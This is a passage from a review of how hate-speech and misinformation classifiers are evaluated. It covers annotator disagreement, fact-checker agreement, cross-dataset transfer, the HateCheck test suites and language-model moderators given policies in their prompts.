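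The majority label therefore depends on who the annotators are, but it is less clear which annotators to recruit. Members of the targeted group are a common suggestion. However, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, starts from the hypothesis that members of the same community often disagree with each other too.

### Separating disagreement from error

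Two annotators may disagree because they hold different views or because one of them slipped. Gordon and colleagues found a way to estimate the share of slips. They used comments that the same person had labelled more than once, often as an attention check. If someone gives two different answers to the same question, at least one of them isn't their usual answer. When f is the chance that a person departs from their usual answer on a yes-or-no question, the chance r that two answers differ is:

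- r = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Their main dataset consists of 1.8 million online comments that Jigsaw collected, each labelled by four to ten people as toxic or not. Toxic here means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, which is broader than hateful. On comments that split annotators about 60 to 40, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so f is about 18%. The researchers then removed the estimated slips from each comment's votes:

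- corrected share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

When six out of ten people call a comment toxic, correcting for slips raises that share to 65%. Slips explain some of the disagreement, but about a third of annotators would still call the comment harmless if they always answered carefully.

Gordon and colleagues next scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. The standard method gives it a perfect score. Scored against the answer each annotator usually gives, it had a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.49 and a ROC AUC of 0.73. (ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, and guessing gets 0.5.) The same change in scoring lowered the ROC AUC of a real classifier based on a popular design from 0.97 to 0.73.

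| Task | Measure | Score of the always-majority classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.73 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 63% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 80% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 91% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 99.7% |

The always-majority classifier makes the most popular decision on every comment, so the fall from 0.97 to 0.73 reflects how many people would object to even the best single decision, rather than errors by the classifier. Its recall is low because scattered "toxic" votes on many mostly harmless comments add up, which is also why label noise hurts on rare classes.

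The 0.73 limit also applies only to yes-or-no decisions. A classifier that output the share of people who find each comment toxic could rank comments better than one that outputs the majority label, and would get a higher ROC AUC. That matters for triage, which relies on ranking. The corrected figures also depend on how the researchers estimate slips. A second method, for datasets without repeated labels, gives 0.81 instead of 0.73.

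Gordon and colleagues checked the correction on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, and took the person's most frequent answer as the truth. The correction moved the ROC AUC only about a third of the way from the uncorrected value towards the value based on those answers.

### One label or several

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Some treat disagreement between annotators as noise, caused by misapplied or unclear guidelines, and would reduce it by training annotators and improving the rules. Others treat it as information that is lost when each post gets a single label. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that trying to minimise disagreement oversimplifies the problem, and that researchers should account for it when they score models.

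Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which annotators follow set rules, from descriptive labelling, in which they give their own opinions. They argue that each suits a different use of the data. They criticise most existing datasets for doing neither, because these have too few rules to represent one policy and too few annotators to represent the public.

For a platform with a written policy, prescriptive labels, which record whether a post breaks a rule, make decisions easier to defend. The platform can tell a user which rule a removed post broke, and the user can challenge that rule. Annotators' personal opinions don't provide a rule to cite or challenge. Opinion surveys are useful for deciding what the rules should be and, later, for predicting which decisions users will dispute.

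Prescriptive labels require someone to choose a rule, and a rule written without the people it is meant to protect can be bad even if annotators apply it consistently. Good rules also take a lot of work to write. A leaked set of Facebook's guidelines from 2021 ran to 300 pages, and no guidelines cover every post. Few dataset makers do this work. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, they list only 10 whose makers held meetings to refine the guidelines and 13 whose makers trained their annotators.

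Some recent work tries to keep every annotator's label. A classifier can learn a soft label, such as 67% hateful and 33% offensive if annotators split two to one, or it can learn to predict each annotator's label separately. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared both methods with ordinary majority labels on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

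| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One prediction per annotator, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Neither method improved accuracy on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the labels are the problem and that better training can't fix it. But they measured accuracy against the majority label, so a model got no credit for learning a minority's view, and averaging 106 annotators' predictions moves the result back towards the majority. The one clear gain was that the models were less confident on the posts they got wrong. A platform could use that to send uncertain posts to a human, though averaging so many predictions would make almost any model less confident.

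HateXplain's annotators marked the words that justified their labels, which made it possible to test whether they disagreed because they had misread the posts. On posts disputed between "hateful" and "offensive", the marked words overlapped about as much between annotators who chose different labels as between those who chose the same one (0.59 against 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). Annotators apparently saw the same evidence but drew the line between the two labels in different places. This supports the view that such disagreement isn't carelessness, although the test didn't measure whether annotators would give the same answers a week later.

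Scoring methods are changing too. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement with two tasks. In one, systems predicted the distribution of annotators' labels for each item, and in the other they predicted the label a particular annotator would choose. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model examples of an annotator's earlier labels and found that it could predict that person's labels effectively. Combining these predictions also gave competitive results on the first task. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) separates posts on which annotators agree from those on which they disagree and scores models on each group. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) investigates whether the spread of a post's ratings can be predicted from its text alone.

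Soft labels from three annotators are crude. If exactly half the population would call a post hateful, three annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per post, which is feasible only for very small datasets. Gordon and colleagues point out that a platform must still either remove a post or leave it up, however well a system predicts the spread of opinion. The most practical of these ideas for moderation is to report scores separately for unanimous and disputed posts, which requires no new labels if dataset makers publish each annotator's answer.

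### Fact-checkers and crowds

Studies differ widely on how often professional fact-checkers agree, partly because they measure different things. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared more than 22,000 fact-checks that the American sites Snopes and PolitiFact published between 2016 and August 2022. Only 749 of Snopes's claims had a match at PolitiFact, and the two sites gave the same rating to 521 of those (69.6%).

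The researchers then read the 228 mismatches. They attributed 98 to the sites' different rating scales, 59 to a different focus and 57 to claims that were similar but not identical. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "false", while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because members' office budgets had gone up. After these adjustments, Lee and colleagues found one real contradiction. The adjustments were their own judgments, made after seeing the ratings, so this is the estimate most favourable to agreement between the sites.

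Fact-checkers rarely disagree on whether a claim is true or false, but they agree much less on how false it is. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and truths, and less well on statements in between. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two organisations on statements by Donald Trump, and found moderate agreement on how deceptive a statement was and nearly complete agreement on whether it was true. But the study was about false and misleading statements, and high agreement on "false" is to be expected when almost everything in a sample is false. Percentage agreement on hate-speech labels is high for the same reason when few posts in a sample are hateful.

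Agreement is lower on the kind of material that a platform sends for checking. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, obtained 207 news articles from Facebook, whose systems had chosen them for being viral, about politics or health, or likely to be false. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article and rated it true, misleading, false or impossible to determine. All three gave the same verdict for 49.3%, two agreed for 42.0%, and all three differed for 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. On a graded scale of accuracy, the average correlation between two fact-checkers was 0.62 overall, 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for others.

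Allen and colleagues then asked 1,128 Americans, recruited online, to rate the same articles from the headline and opening sentences alone. They averaged the ratings within crowds that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When participants could see the publisher's name, the average rating from eight people per article correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly below the 0.62 correlation between fact-checkers. With 22 people per article, the correlation was 0.66.

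The study compared the crowd's ratings with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than a single fact-checker's rating, so the result doesn't quite mean that 22 amateurs are better than a professional. By the usual formula for averaging noisy ratings, a correlation of 0.66 with the average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. That is still impressive for people who read only a headline and did no research.

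The crowd had trouble with the same articles as the professional fact-checkers. A crowd of 26 people who saw the publisher's name separated true articles from the rest with a ROC AUC of 0.86. The figure was 0.90 to 0.92 on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 0.74 to 0.78 where they disagreed. The feasibility test in the last section also found that some claims can't be judged from their text at all.

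These participants were paid to rate what the researchers chose, while people on a live platform choose what to rate. X's Community Notes lets users write notes under misleading posts and shows a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that raters avoid notes that take effort to assess, which could make the system less useful. If so, plausible falsehoods are the most likely to go without a note because they take the most effort to check, and a dataset that treats posts without notes as true would mislabel them. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) examines how much note writers rely on professional fact-checkers. When a note relies on a fact-check, their agreement isn't independent evidence that either is right.

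The main problem for misinformation classifiers is that a true-or-false label puts the dividing line where fact-checkers agree least. Researchers who reduce LIAR's six grades to two, for example, must split them near the middle. A "half true" statement may count as true and a slightly worse one as false, although another fact-checker could easily have graded them the other way round. Leaving out the middle grades would make the test too easy, just as discarding disputed posts does.

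The verdicts from Allen and colleagues' study also suggest how high a classifier can legitimately score. Suppose a classifier always gave the verdict that most of the three fact-checkers chose, or any one of their verdicts if all differed. It would match all three fact-checkers on the 49.3% of articles where they agreed, two of them on the 42.0% where one dissented, and one on the 8.7% where all differed. On average it would match an individual fact-checker's verdict 0.493 + 0.420 × 2/3 + 0.087 × 1/3 = 80% of the time. If a classifier scored 95% on such articles against a single fact-checker's four-way verdicts, the most likely explanation would be a leak or a shortcut.

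## Tests on other datasets and on purpose-written cases

If a classifier's score depends on a data leak, a shortcut or the habits of one group of annotators, the score should fall when the posts come from somewhere else. Researchers check this by running the classifier on a different test without changing it. Some use a dataset that another team collected and labelled. Others write short test cases, each meant to expose one kind of mistake.

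### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The audit by Arango and colleagues included one such test, in which two systems trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored about 47 on HatEval. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, ran the same kind of test on 13 datasets. They kept only English tweets, removed near-duplicates across datasets, and reduced every labelling scheme to "hateful" or "not hateful". That left 83,230 tweets, a third of them hateful. They trained four language models on each dataset separately and tested every resulting classifier on 12 test sets. (One dataset had no harmless tweets, so they used it only when merging the data.)

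The table shows the single training set that gave each model its best overall average. All figures are macro-F1.

| Model | Best single training set | Its own test set | Average of the other 11 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | Comments rated on ten scales, such as respect and insult | 89.3 | 55.5 |
| TimeLMs | Tweets on sexism and racism | 87.7 | 58.6 |
| RoBERTa | Tweets on sexism and racism | 86.3 | 57.7 |
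| BERT | Tweets on the 2020 US election | 73.5 | 55.8 |

Even these classifiers lost between 18 and 34 points on datasets they weren't trained on. One test set makes the averages look worse than they should. It covers prejudice against East Asians during the pandemic, and 746 of its 767 test tweets count as hateful once its labels are reduced to two. TimeLMs, trained on sexism and racism data, scored 9.8 on it, whereas labelling every tweet hateful would score 49.

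TimeLMs did better when trained on the merged datasets, averaging 70.7 over the 12 test sets, against 61.0 when trained on its best single dataset. Nearly half of that gain comes from the East Asian test set, and without it the averages are 71.0 and 65.7. The merged training data includes tweets from every dataset in the test, so the 70.7 is weak evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar posts.

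Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected tweets from two awareness days in 2022, International Women's Day and the day against homophobia, and had one expert label them. On the 171 usable tweets, models trained on all the datasets merged together beat those trained on the best single dataset by at most 4.4 points, and BERT did not improve at all. Much smaller samples drawn from all the datasets, half hateful and half not, gave better results. RoBERTa scored 78.3 after training on 1,146 such tweets and 56.2 after training on all 58,213. The size of that gap is unreliable because only 20 of the 171 tweets are hateful, so each one moves recall by five points. The same small samples also beat single datasets of equal size on the 12 regular test sets, by 2.7 to 10.3 points. More varied training data therefore seems to help even when the amount stays the same, although the even balance of the classes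 may account for some of the gain.

The best dataset to train on is less clear, because it was not the same for all four models in the table, and three different datasets came out best for at least one. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of earlier transfer tests, found too little consistency between studies to say what makes a dataset transfer well. Some pairs of datasets do transfer well to each other. For example, classifiers trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets did well on another offensive-language dataset, and vice versa, probably because both teams had used similar search terms.

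Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models*, made the largest comparison. They standardised the labels of nine datasets, built 1,698 classifiers of four types, and trained a random forest to predict each classifier's performance from features of the model and the data. A classifier had to do well on its own dataset to do well elsewhere. The labels it was trained on and scored against mattered as much, as did the share of words in the new dataset that it had never seen. Training on "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" posts transferred better than training on "hate speech". This may be because offensive posts use much the same swear words everywhere, while the language of hate speech changes with its target.

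### Four reasons for a fall

A lower score on someone else's data doesn't show that a classifier is weak, because differing definitions of hate speech alone can lower the score a lot. Suppose a test set has 1,000 tweets, of which 400 are labeled "hateful", and 100 of those attack a political party. A classifier that perfectly applies a definition that excludes attacks on political parties flags only the other 300. Its recall is 75% and its macro-F1 is 0.89, which is 11 points below a perfect score even though it made no mistakes under its own definition.

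Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, found that dataset makers define equivalent labels so differently that most public datasets are incompatible. "Hate speech" in Davidson and colleagues' data is close to "hate speech" in HatEval but very different from "racism" and "sexism" in Waseem and Hovy's. Merging datasets hides these differences but doesn't remove them. For one dataset of offensive tweets, for example, Antypas and Camacho-Collados counted every insult aimed at a group as hate, assuming the group was probably protected.

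Differences in topic may also explain why classifiers do worse on other datasets. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained a classifier on toxic Wikipedia comments and ran it on tweets. It caught 94% of the tweets that Founta and colleagues' annotators had called abusive, and practically all of the explicitly obscene ones, but was poorly suited to finding sexist and racist tweets. It correctly classified only 26% of the few harmless tweets that were as explicit as the obscene ones. The skill that transferred was mostly recognizing swear words. Topic can't be the whole explanation, though. Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained BERTweet on one dataset about sexism, where it scored 87, but it scored 52 on the other dataset that is mainly about sexism.

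The share of hateful posts also affects the score, as the East Asian test set shows. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) controls for this by resampling the harmless posts until every dataset is 30% hateful, then varying only which group the hate targets.

The last cause is overfitting, which inflates a classifier's score on its original dataset. If a random split let the classifier benefit from authors or topic words that appear in both the training and test data, the score of 87 overstated its performance, and 52 is its score without that help.

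Most transfer studies change all four things at once and report one score. Researchers can remove the first, the difference in definitions, by relabeling just a few hundred of the test posts under the training set's definition. If the classifier's score recovers, the difference in definitions caused the drop. If it doesn't, the classifier may also perform poorly on a platform whose posts resemble the test set.

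### Hate speech without the usual words

Almost all the datasets in these tests began with a keyword search, so even a classifier that transfers well between them may miss hate that no keyword finds. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, tried to collect such posts with pooling, a method that search-engine researchers use to decide which documents people should judge. (It has nothing to do with merging datasets.) They proceeded as follows:

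1. They drew a large random sample of tweets, without keywords.
2. They trained five types of classifier on each of five existing datasets and had all of them score every tweet.
3. They kept each tweet that at least one classifier had scored above a threshold.
4. They picked 4,999 of these at random, and three people labelled each one.

Dropping tweets with self-contradictory answers left 4,725, of which about 14% were hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from a standard list of hate terms, there were 14.6 hateful tweets that contained none, compared with 10.4 in Founta and colleagues' data.

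Rahman and colleagues then tested three existing designs and report a drastic drop in performance. The best of them, BERT, had an F1 on hateful tweets of 47.8 where a listed word was present and 26.7 where it was not. They had trained all three on 80% of the new tweets, so the results don't measure how well a classifier transfers to a new dataset. The 26.7 is also uncertain, because only 15 hateful test tweets lacked a listed word. BERT found four of them, so its true recall on such tweets could lie anywhere between about 8% and 55%, compared with 55% on tweets with listed words.

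The labels are also unreliable. Annotators agreed on 72% of tweets, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16. One example of hate without hate words is a joke that anyone who controls all three branches of government and still gets nothing done must be a Republican. If the definition of hate speech is limited to attacks based on characteristics such as race and religion, a classifier would be right not to flag this joke. The low scores therefore plausibly show that classifiers rely on certain words, but they don't measure how much hate a platform's classifier misses. The method also didn't completely remove the old datasets' influence, because it couldn't select a tweet that none of the 25 classifiers had flagged as possible hate.

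### New events, topics and publishers

For misinformation, the equivalent test uses stories, sources or years that were absent from the classifier's training data. *Yesterday's News* has the broadest set of such tests. Its dataset, misinfo-general, contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. Each is labelled "reliable" or "unreliable" according to its publisher's rating on Media Bias/Fact Check. The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3 on different parts of the dataset, each time holding back one kind of article for testing.

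They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depends less than F1 on how common each class is:

- MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Kept out of training | MCC on articles like those in training | MCC on the articles kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about Covid-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
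| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The least prolific publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| "Questionable" sites, which imitate reliable news | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The model's performance didn't drop on Covid-19 news, which is surprising given how badly the rumour classifiers did on an unfamiliar news event. But the labels here apply to publishers, and publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about everything else. The test therefore shows that a publisher's style carries over to a new event, not that the model could recognise a false claim about a new virus.

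Accuracy fell most when the training and test publishers differed in political leaning. A model trained on left-leaning and centrist publishers was not much better than chance at telling reliable right-leaning publishers from unreliable ones. A platform that used this model could fairly be accused of bias, and testing on a random split of the data would not reveal the problem.

Even on data like its training data, the model scored only 0.46, far below the near-perfect scores on ISOT. The dataset hides the publishers, which removes many of the easy clues. The researchers had also frozen most of the model's weights, so a fully trained model might do better. *Yesterday's News* reviews earlier studies that found the same pattern between separate datasets. In one of them, classifiers did worse on similar unseen data even when the period or topic was held constant.

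### HateCheck

A transfer test gives one number but doesn't show what caused it. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the test posts themselves, so they knew what each one tested. HateCheck has 29 functional tests, a software engineering term for checks that a program gives the specified output for a specified input. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, such as threats, dehumanising comparisons and hate spelled with spaces between the letters. The other 11 cover harmless text that looks like hate.

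They began with 59 candidate tests, taken from earlier research and from interviews with 21 staff at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems catch people who quote hate to condemn it, and this became one of the tests. The researchers left out anything without a clear answer, such as humour.

The researchers made most of the 3,901 cases from 460 template sentences, filling each one in turn with the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people. Five trained annotators then labelled each case. Their agreement was unusually high for hate speech (Fleiss' kappa of 0.93), which reflects that the cases were written to be unambiguous. In 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers dropped these and all other cases from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

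Each harmless case is a near copy of a hateful one. "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants" differ by one word. A classifier that associates "immigrants" with hate flags both, and one that reacts only to swearing flags neither, so each gets one right. A classifier has to take account of the verb to get both right. An ordinary test set can easily miss the association between "immigrants" and hate, because a search for hate against immigrants brings back few tweets that praise them.

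The researchers tested two versions of BERT, one trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset and the other on Founta and colleagues', along with Perspective API's "identity attack" score. The figures are the percentage of cases each got right in late 2020.

| Kind of case | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike ("I hate immigrants") | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
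| Praise ("I love immigrants") | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Neutral mention of a group | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Slur used as an attack | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| Slur reclaimed by its targets | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
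| Swearing at nobody | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |

All three classifiers could tell harmless swearing from hateful swearing, but they almost always failed to account for a "no" in front of a threat. The two BERT classifiers got 63% and 60% of cases right, while labelling every case hateful would have got 69%. Their macro-F1 scores on their own held-out tweets were about 70, which is respectable for those datasets but doesn't reveal these failures.

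The BERT classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' data got every case right for one reclaimed slur and every case wrong for three others, so it had learned to label each word the same way regardless of context. The template sentences are identical except for the group named, so they also show how accuracy varies by group. The same classifier was right on 35% of the template cases about women and on 69% to 74% of those about the other six groups. The BERT classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data did worst on cases about disabled people, at 37%. Both classifiers have the same architecture, so the training data is the likely cause of the difference between them. Perspective was right about 80% of the time for every group.

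A fourth system, the commercial filter SiftNinja, scored very well on some kinds of harmless case because it flagged almost nothing. It got 96% of negated hate right but caught only 9% of the hateful cases. A score on one kind of harmless case therefore means little without the score on its hateful counterpart.

HateCheck also doesn't measure how often each kind of post occurs. If posts that quote hate to condemn it are rare on a platform, a classifier could wrongly flag them and still have good precision overall, though its errors would fall on people who speak up against hate. Neutral mentions of Muslims or women are extremely common, so a classifier that flags four out of five of them, as one did here, would send moderators a huge number of harmless posts. Röttger and colleagues say the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a weakness, but a pass shows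 only that this particular weakness is absent.

### Other languages and a platform's own rules

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten languages, with 36,582 cases. Native speakers who had worked on hate speech adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally. They dropped reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the languages, and added local tricks for evading filters, such as writing Mandarin in Latin letters. Annotators disagreed more often than on the English cases. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to annotators not following the guidelines, and kept every case.

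One multilingual model, trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, had a macro-F1 of 84.7 on held-out Spanish tweets but 69.5 on Spanish test cases written for the purpose. For Italian, the scores were 76.3 and 69.6. On the written cases, it did slightly better in Mandarin (71.5), without any Mandarin hate speech in its training data, and worst in Hindi (58.1). It classified only 10% to 44% of negated hateful statements correctly, depending on the language. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends this kind of testing to eight languages and varieties of Southeast Asia, including Thai, Tagalog and Singlish, with up to 27 tests for each.

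These suites all use a general definition of hate speech, whereas a platform enforces its own. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead tests classifiers against the 41 hate speech rules that Facebook published in November 2022, which range from dehumanising comparisons to advertisements for changing someone's sexual orientation. Graduate students searched existing datasets for posts that break each rule. They found only three for the rule on such advertisements, so a classifier trained on public data has had almost no examples to learn it from. They filled the gaps with examples that they or GPT-3 wrote, and other people checked whether each example matched its rule. For each rule they also looked for harmless text as similar as possible to the hateful examples. The finished test has 7,704 examples.

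Four widely used classifiers missed an average of 34% of the hateful examples in Facebook's two most severe tiers, and 59% and 52% in the other two. They wrongly flagged between 36% and 52% of the harmless examples, depending on the tier. These rates don't apply to a real platform, because most of the examples come from DynaHate, a dataset containing many sentences that people wrote to trick classifiers, and Zheng and colleagues picked the hardest harmless ones. The comparison between rules is more useful. A platform can use it to see which of its rules a given classifier hardly enforces.

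Zheng and colleagues also trained RoBERTa twice, once on nine ordinary hate speech datasets and once on those datasets plus half of HateModerate. The table gives the percentage of all examples that each version and OpenAI's moderation service got wrong.

| Test | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with HateModerate added | OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 36.5 | 19.9 | 1.1 |
| HateModerate | 42.3 | 27.5 | 36.5 |
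| HatEval tweets | 48.5 | 48.5 | 36.3 |
| Tweets on the 2020 US election | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| HateXplain posts | 22.1 | 20.1 | 29.9 |

The extra training nearly halved the errors on HateCheck but hardly changed them on real posts. Some of the improvement may come from leakage, since 457 of HateModerate's examples come from HateCheck. On the election tweets, the retrained model missed 66% of the hate, up from 53%.

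OpenAI's service made almost no mistakes on HateCheck, but it missed 75% of the hateful tweets in HatEval and 95% of those about the election. Its error rate on the election tweets was still only 9.8%, because only about one in ten of them is hateful. Some of these misses probably come from different definitions of hate, as the election dataset counts hate against political opponents. HateCheck had also been public for more than two years when the service was tested, so its cases may have been in the service's training data.

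## Tests of language models and commercial moderation services

A large language model can moderate posts without the labelled examples used to train the classifiers in the earlier sections. The platform puts its written policy and the post into a prompt and asks which rule, if any, the post breaks. The model picks one of the permitted answers and sometimes gives a reason. When the policy changes, the platform edits the prompt instead of paying people to label a new training set. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has begun moving moderation work to such models.

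Companies offer automated moderation in several forms. A general chat model such as GPT-4o can apply any policy that fits in its prompt. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models with extra training for moderation. ShieldGemma takes a policy and a text, and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether the text violates the policy. Decision models, such as Jev from the company TypeSafe, take a written question and a list of answers, and return one of the answers with a probability. Moderation endpoints, such as OpenAI's, take only the text and score it against the company's fixed categories.

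A model that has seen no labelled tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset can't learn from them that "football" is a sign of sexism. Testing such a model avoids some of the earlier distortions but introduces others. The test posts are public, so the model may have read them, labels included, during training. Its verdict also depends on the wording of the prompt. The labels follow the dataset makers' definitions, which may differ from the policy in the prompt.

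### New models on old datasets

The newest models in these tests are OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compared them with Jev, several open decision models and two conventionally trained classifiers. None of the tests includes the strongest public models of late 2026, and several use models from 2024.

Each model received the dataset's own definition of hate speech and had to answer "hate" or "non-hate". Of the four datasets, DynaHate and HateCheck consist of sentences that people wrote for testing. Measuring Hate Speech contains real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and HateXplain contains real posts from Twitter and Gab, a network with little moderation. All figures are macro-F1.

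| Model | DynaHate | HateCheck | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.7 | 97.6 | 68.2 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8 | 97.4 | 69.1 | 67.7 |
| Jev | 82.6 | 96.0 | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| Decider, a small open decision model | 58.6 | 73.0 | 80.1 | 67.7 |
| DistilBERT, trained on the same dataset | 80.3 | – | 80 to 82 | 80 to 82 |

DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, beat GPT-6 Sol by roughly 12 to 14 points on the Measuring Hate Speech comments. This is probably because DistilBERT was trained on 26,101 examples labeled by the dataset's annotators, while GPT-6 Sol was given only a short definition, rather than because DistilBERT understands the comments better. The advantage disappeared on HateCheck, where DistilBERT, trained on the same comments, scored 27.3, compared with 24 for labeling every case harmless.

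The models score low on real posts partly because they confuse merely offensive language with hate speech. On HateXplain, Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Sol caught 78%, and 64% of the posts it flagged were hateful. When the models could also answer "offensive", Sol still labeled 42% of the offensive posts as hate. A simple word-count classifier trained on HateXplain scored slightly higher than Sol on this three-way task (63.9 against 60.4).

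Memorization is probably not the main reason for the high scores on HateCheck, although the test has been public since 2020 and its cases may be in the newer models' training data. Paschalides and colleagues say they can't rule out such exposure for any of their datasets. HateXplain is also several years old, but neither OpenAI model did well on it, so if they were exposed to it, they did not learn its labels. HateCheck's cases are unambiguous by design, which is enough to explain why a capable model classifies nearly all of them correctly. Researchers could settle the question by testing the models on cases written after their training ended.

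The models differ much more in cost than in quality. On HateCheck's short texts, Jev cost $0.033 per 1,000 texts, Luna $0.120 and Sol $1.177. At those prices, classifying the 375 million tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' one-day dataset would cost about $12,000 with Jev, $45,000 with Luna and $440,000 with Sol. A platform might therefore run a cheap model on every post and send only the posts it classifies with low confidence to an expensive one. In an exploratory test, Paschalides and colleagues sent the least confident verdicts of Laya, a small open decision model, to Sol, and macro-F1 rose on all three datasets they tried.

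### What a definition in the prompt does

If a language model applied policies faithfully, giving it a dataset's definition should bring its verdicts closer to that dataset's labels. Paschalides and colleagues tested this on the six decision-model setups and on CoPE, a model trained specifically to apply a supplied policy. They ran each with and without the definition on all four datasets, for 28 comparisons. Agreement with the labels rose significantly in eight, fell significantly in eight and showed no clear change in twelve. CoPE's agreement fell on three of the four datasets.

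The averages don't show how many verdicts changed. Adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the decision models' answers, depending on the model and dataset. On DynaHate, it changed one small open model's verdicts on 21% of the texts, 7% from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. An even smaller model changed almost one in five of its verdicts on the same dataset, but its macro-F1 moved by less than a point. A platform that rewords its policy could therefore change many of its verdicts while its test score barely moves.

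Falling agreement doesn't prove that a model ignored the definition, because the annotators may not have followed it either. For HateXplain, there was no certain definition to supply, so Paschalides and colleagues used the one from Davidson and colleagues' earlier dataset. Testing whether a model applies a policy requires posts that people have carefully labelled under that policy. This comparison did not include the two OpenAI models, so it's unknown whether a definition helps them more.

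Paschalides and colleagues also split each definition into smaller questions, such as whether a text targets people for a protected characteristic and whether it is abusive, and combined the answers by a fixed rule. On the three datasets other than HateCheck, this significantly helped in 6 of 30 comparisons and hurt in 11. Neither OpenAI model gained from it. It helped most with models that had been flagging nearly everything, because a single "no" was enough to clear a post. The same rule can make a cautious model miss more hate speech. Decider's recall on HateCheck, for example, fell from 76% to 17%. Splitting the questions does give a platform a record of which condition decided the verdict, which a human reviewer can check on appeal.

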